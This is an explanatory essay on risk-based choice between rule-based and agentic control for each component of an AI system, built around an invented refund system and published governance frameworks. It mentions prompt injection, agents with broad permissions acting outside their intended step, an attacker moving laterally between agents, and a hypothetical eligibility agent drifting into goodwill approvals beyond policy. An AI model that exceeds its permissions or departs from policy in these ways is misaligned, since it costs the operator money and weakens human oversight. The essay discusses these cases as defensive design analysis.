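# Choosing rule-based or agentic control for each component of an AI system according to risk

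## What makes a component rule-based or agentic

A multi-component AI system is software that joins one or more AI models to ordinary program code, databases and outside services. Customer-service desks and coding tools often work this way. The models are usually large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. Each component has its own inputs, outputs and task, and an engineer can replace it without rebuilding the rest. A component is rule-based if a programmer has written each step in advance, and agentic if a model works out the next step as it goes. Designers may want to choose between the two separately for each component, because the components of one system can do very different amounts of damage.

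*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) divides the components of these systems into models, algorithms and tools. Models predict, classify or generate. Algorithms are deterministic logic that dispatches requests, checks outputs, combines results and enforces limits. Tools give access to external resources, such as a search index or a code interpreter. Explicit control logic connects the components and determines both control flow and data flow, which are easy to confuse. Control flow covers which step runs next and who or what decides that, while data flow covers which information reaches each step.

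One reason to split up a system is to reduce cost and delay. In three case studies, Gravara and colleagues came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single model's accuracy while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. The other reason is to contain faults. Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that reliability depends chiefly on architecture, because boundaries between components confine a fault to where it arose. Nowaczyk's example is a system that diagnoses faults in the electric power systems of a vehicle fleet. A generative model drafts hypotheses and proposes actions, while other components check the proposals, simulate them and have the authority to act. If the model misreads an overheating battery, a separate check can still catch the mistake before it affects the vehicle.

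### A refund system

The following example is invented. An online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a year, about 27 a day, and handles them with six components.

| Component | Receives | Produces | Can read, change or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | The customer's email or web form, with any photographs | A record of the order number, the item, the complaint and what the customer wants | Reads the message; changes nothing |
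| Gathering evidence | That record | A case file | Reads order history, delivery tracking and the customer's earlier refunds; changes nothing |
| Deciding eligibility | The case file and the shop's refund policy | "Refund" or "no refund", with a reason | Has no connection to any outside system |
| Calculating the amount | The items to refund | A sum of money | Reads records of prices, discounts and postage |
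| Paying | The sum and the reference of the original payment | A confirmation or an error | Triggers a transfer from the shop's account |
| Replying | The decision, the reason and the sum | A message to the customer | Sends email in the shop's name |

A refusal skips calculation and payment and goes straight to the reply. Otherwise the components run in the order of the table.

Only the paying component moves money. The evidence component changes nothing, but it reads more personal data than any other component. The eligibility component has no outside connections, but if it wrongly outputs "refund", the error carries through the calculation to the transfer. Everything downstream also depends on a message written by a stranger.

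### Three ways to build the same component

The shop could build its eligibility component in any of three ways.

A rule-based component follows steps and decisions fixed in advance by code or explicit rules. For example, a rule-based component that handles refund requests would approve a refund if the parcel arrived no more than 30 days ago, the item is not on the exclusion list, and the customer has not already had a refund for it.

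As a model step, the component would call a learned model once, at a fixed place in a fixed sequence. Code sends the case file and the policy to a language model, which returns one of two answers, and the code handles everything else. The model can weigh a complaint that no rule covers, such as a sofa that arrived smelling of smoke.

As an agentic component, it would contain a model that chooses its next actions and tools while it runs. The model might check the tracking record again, compare the photographs with an earlier claim, write to the customer for another picture, and stop when it has enough information. The shop would have to connect the model to more systems than the table allows. One request might take three steps, and a nearly identical one might take twelve.

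Switching a component between rule-based and agentic control need not change the rest of the system. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes SemTalk, software that turns diagrams of business processes into running programs. A designer can assign any activity in the diagram to a script, a software service, a person or an agent, and the diagram still determines the order of activities and the conditions for each branch.

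The usual wording for this distinction comes from *Building effective agents*, an article Anthropic published in December 2024. It defines workflows as systems in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". According to the article, most agents have a simple technical design in which a language model uses tools in a loop, taking the result of each action into account before the next.

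That distinction applies to whole systems, and even those are not always classified the same way. The article treats one pattern as a workflow even though, by its own description, a central model determines the subtasks from the input and hands them to other models. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, reports that some authors classify the same pattern as an agent. They reserve the word "autonomous" for designs in which a model, rather than the designer, determines how many model calls a task takes. Under the definitions given above, the central model is agentic because it chooses what happens next.

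Other sources from 2026 define agents differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, count a system as an agent only if it plans, acts and observes the outcome in a repeating loop. They acknowledge that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops, so a loop alone doesn't show that a model is in control. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, finds no consensus on a definition. It instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps, and notes that some software agents decide by deterministic rules. Weber's minimal definition counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent. A model step in the refund system would be an agent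 in Weber's survey but not in the Australian report, so comparing findings about "agents" across sources requires checking what each source counts as one.

By March 2026, Anthropic had started to draw the line between rule-based and agentic control within a single system. Its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line where someone has designed the overall flow in advance, but a skilled worker makes decisions at each station. A fully autonomous agent decides for itself which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop. An agent can therefore be one step of a workflow, so it makes more sense to classify each step than the whole product.

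### Four hard cases

A rule-based component can be unpredictable. Suppose the shop's refund policy grows to 4,000 rules, with exceptions to the exceptions. Nobody can predict what it will decide about an unusual order, but it is still rule-based because the rules settle the decision before the request arrives. The same request will follow the same path to the same answer as long as nobody edits the rules, and staff can still trace a decision afterwards. Some of the comfort people take in rules depends on mistakenly assuming that rule-based components are always predictable.

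A model that only picks among fixed branches is harder to classify. In routing, a model (or an older kind of classifier) labels a customer's query as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and code sends it down the matching path. Anthropic counts this as a workflow. The eligibility model step works the same way, since "no refund" skips the payment. The model's output steers the control flow, but the designer wrote every branch, the choice happens once at a fixed point, and anyone can list all the paths a request could take. It is reasonable to call this a model step, though a wrong label can still send a case down the most expensive path.

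The picture changes when a branch leads backwards. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026) describes CodeAgent, an application that repairs software in fixed phases. After the verification phase a model has just two options, to edit again or to finish. That looks like routing, but the choice recurs, and so the model also determines how long the run lasts. If the application allowed at most five edits, a designer could again write down every possible sequence of phases. Without a limit the list has no end, and the choice is agentic in a narrow way. (Inside each phase CodeAgent's model works with whatever tools that phase permits, so the phases themselves are agentic in any case.)

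Developers have a good reason to let an agent write code. According to *RunAgent* (2026), language models are generally more reliable at computation when they write a program for it than when they produce the result directly, so the RunAgent system chooses code or a model for each step of a plan. Agent-written code is rule-based if it existed before the input arrived and runs unchanged. If an agent writes the shop's refund calculator in January, an engineer reviews it, and the same file handles every request until December, the calculator is rule-based even though an agent wrote it. If the agent writes a new calculator for each request, its choices affect every calculation, and the agent and its code together form one agentic component. A mistake in the January file recurs in every case it affects, which is bad but makes it easier to find than a mistake in code written for a single request.

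The last case is a fixed sequence in which one step has unrestricted tools, which still counts as a workflow under the March 2026 description. Suppose the evidence step of the refund system were an agent with full access to the shop's computers. It could call the payment service itself, so money could leave at the second step even though the diagram puts payment fifth. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a framework from Amazon's cloud business, lists this among the security concerns even for its most tightly bound class of systems, where designers must keep the AI components from modifying the logic that orders the steps and from escaping their place in it. A fixed sequence restrains an agentic step only as far as the step's permissions do. Each component of such a system should therefore be labelled separately, and the evidence step is agentic.

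### Autonomy, scope of action and capability

A component's permissions determine its scope of action, which is what it can read, change or trigger. Scope is separate from autonomy, which is how far the component acts without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with two agents. One has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has high autonomy and a tiny scope. The other has many tools but stops to get its user's feedback before it continues, which makes its scope wide and its autonomy low.

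Sources use different terms for scope of action. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for something close to it, IMDA calls it "action-space", and AWS also uses "agency" but includes who defines the workflow. The AWS framework gives the example of a calendar assistant. At first the assistant only looks up free times, and a person books the meeting. The second version can send the invitation once the user approves, and the third books the best slot without asking. The second version has a wider scope than the first because it can change calendars, though a person still decides. The third can do much the same things as the second but no longer needs the user's approval. AWS rates both agency and autonomy as rising at every stage, from none to limited to high, so a designer who followed the ratings alone could miss that scope and autonomy are separate controls.

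How much a component does without human involvement doesn't settle whether it is agentic. A script that pays out approved refunds at midnight without supervision is highly autonomous but contains no model, while an agent that needs a clerk's approval before each use of a tool has hardly any autonomy. Several sources don't separate autonomy from the model's control over decisions. Weber defines autonomy as the degree of control left to a language model, and IMDA makes it depend on both how detailed the agent's instructions are and how much people take part. As a result, advice to "reduce autonomy" can mean either replacing a model's decision with a rule or requiring a person to approve it. Writing a rule takes programming effort and reduces flexibility, while human approval takes up staff time every day.

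Capability, meaning what a model is technically able to do, is a further matter. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, compare it with employment. A member of staff may be perfectly able to do a job alone and still have to ask before doing it. In their scheme, capability sets an upper limit on the autonomy an organisation could sensibly grant, and considerations such as impact, reversibility and accountability determine how much it does grant. They apply this to a data-engineering agent in their own company, which they assess at a high level of capability and deliberately hold to a lower level of autonomy. It works in the other direction as well, since a weaker system may get more freedom within a tightly limited task. (Zheng and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, build five-level scales on these ideas.)

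A better model therefore does not by itself entitle a component to wider permissions. If the shop replaced the model in its reply component with a far stronger one, the component would still be able to send email and nothing else. Reid and colleagues caution that capability scores often measure the ability to succeed under given conditions. Many uses depend more on succeeding consistently across repeated trials. A component that handles 10,000 requests a year and is right 99% of the time still makes about 100 errors a year.

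### Robustness, controllability and safety

Designers restrict components for the sake of the whole system, and there they may be after any of three properties.

The US standards agency NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". These circumstances include errors, unusual inputs and attacks. For systems with language models, the attacks include prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction.

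Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm's summary, gives NIST's wording on safety: under defined conditions, a system should not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A claim of safety therefore covers only the conditions somebody has written down. The summary also treats part of safety as robustness, since it asks that a robust system minimise harm in unexpected settings. It is clearer to assess separately whether each design keeps working and whether it causes harm.

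Controllability is how well people can predict, stop, correct and later explain what a system does. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, focuses on intervention. A human or another external agent must be able to observe the system's state, change that state and take over control, ideally within reasonable time and effort. The specification describes controllability as supporting safety, but a controllable system can still be unsafe.

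The refund system can show how all three differ. If its paying component completes every transfer despite network failures, duplicate messages and ten times the normal traffic, it is robust. But it is not safe for the shop's money, because it will pay $4,000 for a $40 kettle if that is the amount in the request.

Conversely, people could have excellent control over a reply component that is not robust at all. It might show each draft to a clerk, log everything and stop as soon as the clerk presses a button, but produce nonsense whenever a customer writes in Portuguese or attaches a sideways photograph.

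Finally, the shop might run a nightly job that counts the day's refund requests and writes the total to a screen in the office. Nobody can interrupt the job once it has started, and it keeps no record of how it reached the total, so its controllability is poor. It is still safe, because it can only change one figure on a screen, and no decision in the shop depends on that figure.

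## How to measure the risk that a component carries

To compare the risk of different components, a designer has to know how much damage their errors do as well as how often they occur. The refund shop's nightly count does no damage however often it is wrong, while the paying component could do serious damage with only five errors a year.

### Seven factors

The core of the measure is three numbers: how often the component acts, how likely an action is to be a harmful error, and how much harm such an error does on average. Multiplying them gives the expected loss, which is the average amount the shop would lose per year over many similar years. The measure excludes harmless errors, such as a reply that describes a grey sofa as silver.

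Four more factors adjust those numbers. One is exposure, the number of people or assets a single error reaches. A mistake in the template behind every reply affects thousands of customers, compared with one for a mistake in a single reply.

Risk also depends on how easily an action can be reversed. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. A change becomes hard to undo once it has triggered an obligation such as a contract or a sale.

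Reversibility only helps if someone notices the error in time. Suppose a software update makes the paying component send every refund twice. The shop issues 20 refunds a day, each for €60, so it overpays €1,200 if a clerk notices that evening and €36,000 if nobody notices for 30 days.

The last factor is whether outsiders can influence the component's input. An attacker searches for inputs that cause errors and reuses them, so an error rate measured on ordinary requests no longer applies. According to Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, the company's reviewers start with this factor. They ask what content an attacker could have written or altered, and if there is none, they regard the agent-specific risk as near zero. That estimate is too low for a component that moves money, because an agent can pay the wrong sum without being attacked.

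IMDA also counts autonomy as a factor that makes errors more likely. This is reasonable, but it becomes circular when a designer uses risk to decide how much autonomy to give a component. A component may score as low-risk only because a clerk approves everything it does, and someone may then conclude that it no longer needs the clerk. To avoid this, the designer can estimate every component's risk under the same assumption, for example that an agent runs it without supervision.

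Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for systems of agents, put some of these factors into a formula:

Risk(a) = Pr(H | e, x, a) × Impact(H) × Exposure(a)

Here *a* is an action the agent might take and *H* is a harmful event. The first term is the probability of *H* if the agent takes the action, given the current evidence *e* and context *x*. Impact is the severity of the harm, and exposure is the range of people or assets the action affects. Sharma and Shah call the formula schematic and note that a complete version would add up the expected harm across all relevant scenarios. For instance, a mistaken transfer might both lose money and reveal a customer's bank details.

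The formula scores a single action, so it leaves out how often a component acts. It also leaves out reversibility, which Sharma and Shah feed separately into the policy that determines whether the agent proceeds, retries, escalates or stops. It has no term for whether anyone would notice the harm in time, and it accounts for attackers only if whoever estimates the probability has considered them. If the impact figure already includes everyone affected, multiplying it by exposure counts them twice.

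### The refund system with an agent in every component

Suppose unsupervised agents run all six components of the refund system. The table gives invented figures for three of them. An eligibility error typically costs the shop the price of an item. A payment error might drop a decimal point, turning €60.00 into €6,000. The cost shown for it is what the shop loses after recovering what it can. A bad reply takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time.

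| Component | Actions a year | Harmful error rate | Errors a year | Cost per error | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding eligibility | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | €60 | €12,000 |
| Paying | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 | €5,000 | €25,000 |
| Replying | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | €5 | €1,500 |

The payment component makes the fewest errors but carries the most risk. It accounts for 5 of the 505 errors but €25,000 of the €38,500 in losses. A team that ranked the components by error rate would start with the replies, where eliminating every error would save only €1,500.

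This ranking could change fairly easily, however. If the shop refuses a fifth of requests, those requests never reach the payment component, and its figure falls to €20,000. That is still the highest, but it would drop below the eligibility figure if the payment component's error rate were under 0.024%, or if staff caught mistakes early enough to recover another €3,000 per mistake. Fraudsters might also discover a wording that the eligibility agent always accepts. If they used it 500 times, they would add €30,000 to that component's losses.

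Measured risk also depends on whose losses are counted. An eligibility error can give away €60 of the shop's money or deny a customer €60 that the shop owes them, and the table counts both equally. The evidence component is not in the table because its worst error, leaking customers' records, has no obvious price.

### Scoring harms that have no price

Scales are one way to include such harms. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer a scoring method for agents that an organisation builds itself. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

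- **Power:** autonomy, scope of decisions, authority to act, reach into other systems, and control over other agents.
- **Consequences:** the scale of potential harm, reversibility, and whether actions form chains or feedback loops.
- **Data:** sensitivity, how long the agent remembers it, harm from combining it, and the routes by which it can leave.

An agent's authority to act scores 1 if the agent only reads or advises, 2 if it creates or changes content, and 3 if it can execute transactions in full.

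The assessor then chooses one of the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues' scale and works out the agent's tier. A score of 3 on any dimension or the top autonomy level puts the agent in Tier 3 (high risk). If the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5, the agent belongs in Tier 2. An agent must score 1 on every dimension to qualify for Tier 1, and the third and fourth autonomy levels can move a borderline case from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Tier 1 requires basics such as documentation and audit logs, Tier 2 adds controls such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 requires measures such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring.

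Liu and colleagues designed the tiers so that averaging cannot hide a high score. In one of their examples, a decision-support tool that only gives advice has an average score of 1.42. It still goes into Tier 3 because it may work with regulated medical or financial data, which gives it a 3 on data sensitivity. They argue that low-risk properties, however many, should not offset a high-risk one. This is convincing for a component like payment, which may keep no memory and control no other agents, because neither property limits how much money it can send to the wrong account.

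Liu and colleagues keep the average to separate low risk from medium, but it never changes the tier under their rules. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1. The tier is the highest single score, unless the autonomy level raises it.

When a method depends on the highest score, a single judgement can change the result. In another example, Liu and colleagues give a typical transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, although they describe such agents as able to execute financial actions, which earns a 3 on their scale. The agent ends up in Tier 2, below the tool that only gives advice. They acknowledge that subjective scoring is a main limitation of the framework.

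The scale is also coarse. When every component of the refund system is an unsupervised agent, autonomy alone gives each one a score of 3, so the component that reads messages is in the same tier as the one that makes payments. Expected loss, by contrast, differs by a factor of almost 17 between payment and replies. The scores are more useful for finding harms that a calculation in euros would miss than for ranking components.

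### Should a system take the tier of its riskiest agent?

Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the same risk tier as its highest-risk agent, because that agent's effects can easily spread to an otherwise low-risk one. The refund system partly supports this, since a mistake in reading a message or deciding eligibility can lead to a wrong payment. IMDA adds that agents often share context, memory and intermediate results, so sensitive data can end up with a less secure agent. Several agents together may also behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each alone. The rule also works even when nobody has mapped all the connections.

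But the rule is burdensome if it determines the controls for every component. The shop would have to arrange third-party validation for its reply agent because a different agent makes payments. Confining the authority to pay to one small component would not lower any tier, even though such confinement is among the best reasons to divide a system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which presents an unrelated framework also called ARC, argues for breaking a system down by what it can do, so that riskier systems receive more scrutiny and low-risk ones less.

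IMDA reports that the automation company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, went into the lowest tier, while production deployments and security changes were in the top 10%. A single tier would have put password resets under the same controls as security changes.

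The highest-tier rule can also be too lenient. Suppose one medium-risk agent can read internal customer notes and another can send email. Together they can leak the notes, which neither could do alone, yet the system is still rated medium-risk because neither agent is rated higher. Khoo and colleagues call such dangers combinatorial risks and list them among the risks that may remain after an organisation has applied its controls.

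It seems better to let risk spread along the connections between components than across the whole system. The eligibility component should inherit the payment risk because its output can cause a payment, but the nightly count should not, because its output reaches no other component. This approach takes more work and depends on an accurate map of the connections, so the highest tier is still a sensible default for an unmapped system. Liu and colleagues list extending their framework to multi-agent systems as future work.

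### Error rates for rare events

The payment calculation depends on an error rate of 0.05%, which the shop probably has no way of knowing. Suppose it tests the agent on ten transfers and all ten are correct. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the standard calculation for this case. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence. For ten successes it is 25.9%, so the test cannot distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

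For larger tests the limit is roughly 3/N. After 1,000 flawless transfers, the payment agent could still have an error rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30 errors a year, costing €150,000. Ruling out a rate of 0.05% takes about 6,000 flawless transfers. These figures assume independent trials, but an agent's repeated actions on the same resource tend to be correlated, so more transfers are needed. If a clerk reviewed the transfers during the test, the result also doesn't show how the agent will behave without the clerk, which is what the shop wants to know.

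A reported failure rate of 0% is even less informative if the report omits the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits what AI developers report about their evaluations, notes that a 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention does not establish that there were no failures.

Better-chosen tests can reduce the number of trials needed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the value of a pass depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe system would perform on the test. If an unsafe system fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single pass shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If the tests are ordinary prompts, on which the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 and the safe one half as often, about 4,400 passes would be needed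 to provide the same evidence. The shop should therefore test payment with duplicate requests, foreign currencies and missing decimal points rather than thousands of routine refunds. It would learn more about whether the agent has a particular weakness, but it would still need to know how often such cases occur to calculate a yearly loss.

Researchers have also tried to forecast rare failures from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one, and extrapolated from the ten highest estimates. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful to a safety team deciding whether to worry, but the same margin would put the payment component's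 €25,000 anywhere from €2,500 to €250,000, a range that includes the eligibility component's figure.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They changed a model's weights to make a rare output common, sampled from the changed model, and then corrected for how much more likely the change had made each output. The method worked for events as rare as one in a billion, but they tested it on models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters and on properties of text, not on agents making payments.

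Deliberately choosing a high estimate only partly solves the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates can raise false alarms and misdirect auditing effort. A designer can at least use a range instead of a single figure and check whether the risk ranking stays the same across it. In the refund system, replies rank lowest unless payment's error rate is below 0.003%, but it is uncertain whether payment or eligibility ranks higher.

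### Harms that an average conceals

Expected loss can mislead even when it is known exactly. Five payment errors a year at €5,000 each cost €25,000. A 1-in-400 chance each year of losing €10 million has the same expected loss, but the shop could cover the payment errors from its budget, while a €10 million loss might put it out of business.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety score that can rate rare, severe violations the same as more frequent minor ones. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent violates a constraint and the average severity of its violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. An agent that does something highly damaging in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99,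 the same as one that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall measure of reliability, because averaging it with consistency and robustness would hide rare catastrophes. They recommend a hard constraint against any deterioration in safety. Safety engineers similarly use safety integrity levels to cap how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For the shop, this means deciding the largest single loss it could survive and ruling out any design that could exceed it, however unlikely that is. It can then fairly compare the remaining designs by expected loss.

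Irreversible harm needs similar treatment, because the shop cannot learn from the first mistake and put it right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the company could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated. The low share suggests that a designer could examine irreversible actions one by one.

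Some screening methods discard the cases that deserve this attention. Khoo and colleagues ask organisations to rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and to keep only the risks that meet a minimum for both. In one of their examples, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which reduces 38 risks to 10. These minimums would exclude a catastrophic risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3.

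### Small risks that add up

The same thresholds also exclude frequent but minor harms, and an organisation that examines risks separately may never add them up. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) raise this as a problem for any division of labour between people and agents. A long sequence of routine decisions may create a larger risk over time, even if each one is low-risk and seems natural to leave to an agent. The paper leaves open how to detect this build-up reliably.

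Part of the problem is repetition. If each action has a probability p of causing a disaster, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A one-in-100,000 failure has a 9.5% chance of happening at least once in the shop's 10,000 requests a year. A supplier that sold the same agent to 1,000 such shops should expect about 100 of these failures a year. The calculation is easy once someone knows p, and the result depends on whether they are assessing one action, one shop or the whole market.

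Decisions that are harmless one at a time but harmful together are harder to deal with. Suppose the eligibility agent starts to approve borderline refunds as a gesture of goodwill. Each costs €60 and is easy to defend. Customers then learn that complaints about a faint smell always succeed, and 1,000 extra claims a year cost the shop €60,000, more than all the errors in the table. A reviewer who looked at any one case might find no error, so these losses would not appear in a measured error rate.

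Data on individual actions can't show how often harm accumulates across them. Anthropic analysed its tool calls in isolation and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences, so harm could still accumulate often even though it found that most calls are low-risk. TrustX ARC scores harm through accumulation, but someone assigns that score in advance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment is a snapshot that may miss later drift. The shop could keep running totals of refunds by product, reason and customer, and investigate when one rises unexpectedly. That would probably expose the claims about smells, but it could miss patterns that nobody thought to track.

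## Matching autonomy to risk, component by component

If unsupervised agents ran the whole refund system, payments would lose the shop about €25,000 a year and replies about €1,500. Controls strict enough for payments would be excessive for replies. The central argument for treating them separately is that a model should have less freedom in a component the more harm that component could do. The argument has four premises:

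1. The components of a system differ in risk.
2. Rules make behaviour more predictable where risk is high.
3. A designer can confine a component's risk to that component.
4. The value lost by using rules in a high-risk component is smaller than the harm avoided.

As risk rises, a model should decide less for itself. People often shorten this to "autonomy should fall as risk rises", which is slightly wrong because a script can also act autonomously. For example, a script that pays approved refunds at midnight runs without any human involvement, and by this argument it is the right choice for payments.

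### What would make the premises false

Components differ in risk partly because the designer gives them different permissions. IMDA describes computer-use agents, which scroll, click and type as a person would and so need no specially built tools. If the shop built all six components this way and gave each a full staff login, the component that reads messages could do as much damage as the one that makes payments.

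A rule-based component is still unpredictable if its input is unpredictable. A script that transfers whatever sum a model has written is no more predictable than the model. Predictable behaviour can also be harmful. If a bug makes a script pay refunds twice, it will do so every time. But the bug will also show up in testing, so an engineer can find it with a single well-chosen request, whereas ruling out a rare error by an agent takes thousands of trials.

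Confinement can fail through a connection nobody considered. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with its counterparts in four other countries, describes an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its permissions. An attacker takes over that component, exploits the agent's stored authorisations, and moves on to the billing and refund agents. The guidance calls component-level analysis insufficient because security risks often come from interactions between components.

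The premise about value is false where rules would do more harm than an agent. Suppose a bank uses fixed rules to block stolen cards, and thieves learn to evade the rules within a week. The component is high-risk, but an agent that notices new patterns might prevent more losses than it causes.

If risk can't be confined to one component, the designer should choose controls for the connected components as a group. If the drawbacks of rules outweigh their benefits, an agent may be the better choice despite the risk.

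### Four stages of automation

Designers were automating parts of a system to different degrees long before language models. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of a person and a machine into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The paper's ten-level scale for decisions runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

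In the refund system, some components acquire and analyse information by reading messages and gathering evidence. Others decide eligibility and the refund amount, and others act by issuing payments and sending replies.

Parasuraman and colleagues gave designers two sets of criteria. The primary criteria concern the human operator: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (failing to check the machine because they trust it too much) and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. A designer chooses a provisional level of automation for each stage using the primary criteria, adjusts it using the secondary ones, and repeats the process as needed. For air traffic control, they recommended extensive automation of information gathering and analysis, but said that in risky situations the computer should only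 suggest a decision to the controller.

This is consistent with the four-premise argument about where to be careful, but it makes the consequences of errors secondary. That makes sense for a control room, where an operator is always present and the main danger is that automation makes the operator worse at the job. The refund shop has no such operator for most requests. The scale also measures how much a machine takes over from a person, not whether the machine follows rules or chooses its own steps.

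### Scales for autonomy and scope

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) discuss agents in regulated settings such as public administration. They use one five-level scale for autonomy and another for scope of action, which they call "agency".

The autonomy scale comes from Feng and colleagues, who define each level by the role of the agent's user.

| Autonomy | Person's role | Division of work |
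|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person directs the work and the agent carries out specific sub-tasks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, passing it back and forth |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the planning and pauses to confirm the direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and pauses for approval before consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the person monitors it and can intervene |

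Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same while its developer changes how the user interacts with it. The user asks about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, but the user can edit it, keep the data analysis and take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over.

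Safin and Balta's own scale covers what the agent can reach. Each level usually includes those below it.

| Scope | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only with the text it receives | Summarise a document |
| 2 | Use safe local tools | Check a form for missing fields |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Search a database of court cases |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Create a draft case note |
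| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Submit a filing or make a payment |

Reversibility belongs to the action, whoever authorises it, so a payment is at level 5 even if a clerk approved it.

Safin and Balta argue that the two scales constrain each other. At higher autonomy people have fewer opportunities to correct mistakes, so the agent's scope should be narrower. They give four sample configurations:

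- **Baseline** (low autonomy, narrow scope): a person pastes in a document, receives a summary and copies it into another system. This is safe but saves little work.
- **Supertool** (low autonomy, wide scope): an agent can update official records or send formal notices, but a person triggers each step.
- **Autonomous monitor** (high autonomy, read-only scope): an agent continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard.
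- **Transformative agent** (high autonomy, wide scope): an agent carries out an entire procurement process and writes to official records at each step. Safin and Balta consider this the most valuable configuration and the hardest to deploy.

Safin and Balta also draw curves that connect configurations they consider equally viable. They sketched the curves without data and assume no formal relationship between the scales, so a designer can't use the curves to work out how much scope an agent should lose when it moves from level 3 autonomy to level 4.

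The scales are also designed only for agents. The midnight payment script has level 5 autonomy and level 5 scope, which puts it alongside the transformative agent even though it contains no model. A designer therefore has to choose between rules and a model before the scales are much help.

### Six ways to move a component

Safin and Balta list six tactics for changing an agent's position on the scales. The refund examples here are invented.

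| Tactic | How it works | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The workflow always pauses for a person at a fixed step | A clerk approves every refund over €500 |
| Escalation | The agent pauses when it assesses that it cannot or should not continue | An agent hands a contradictory complaint to a clerk |
| Multi-agent delegation | A specialised agent takes over a sub-task from a person | An agent summarises long complaints for the clerk |
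| Tool provisioning | The designer adds or removes tools | The evidence agent loses its email tool |
| Tool fencing | A tool accepts only certain targets or values | The order search accepts only the current customer's number |
| Write staging | A change remains a draft until someone or something commits it | A transfer stays pending until the evening |

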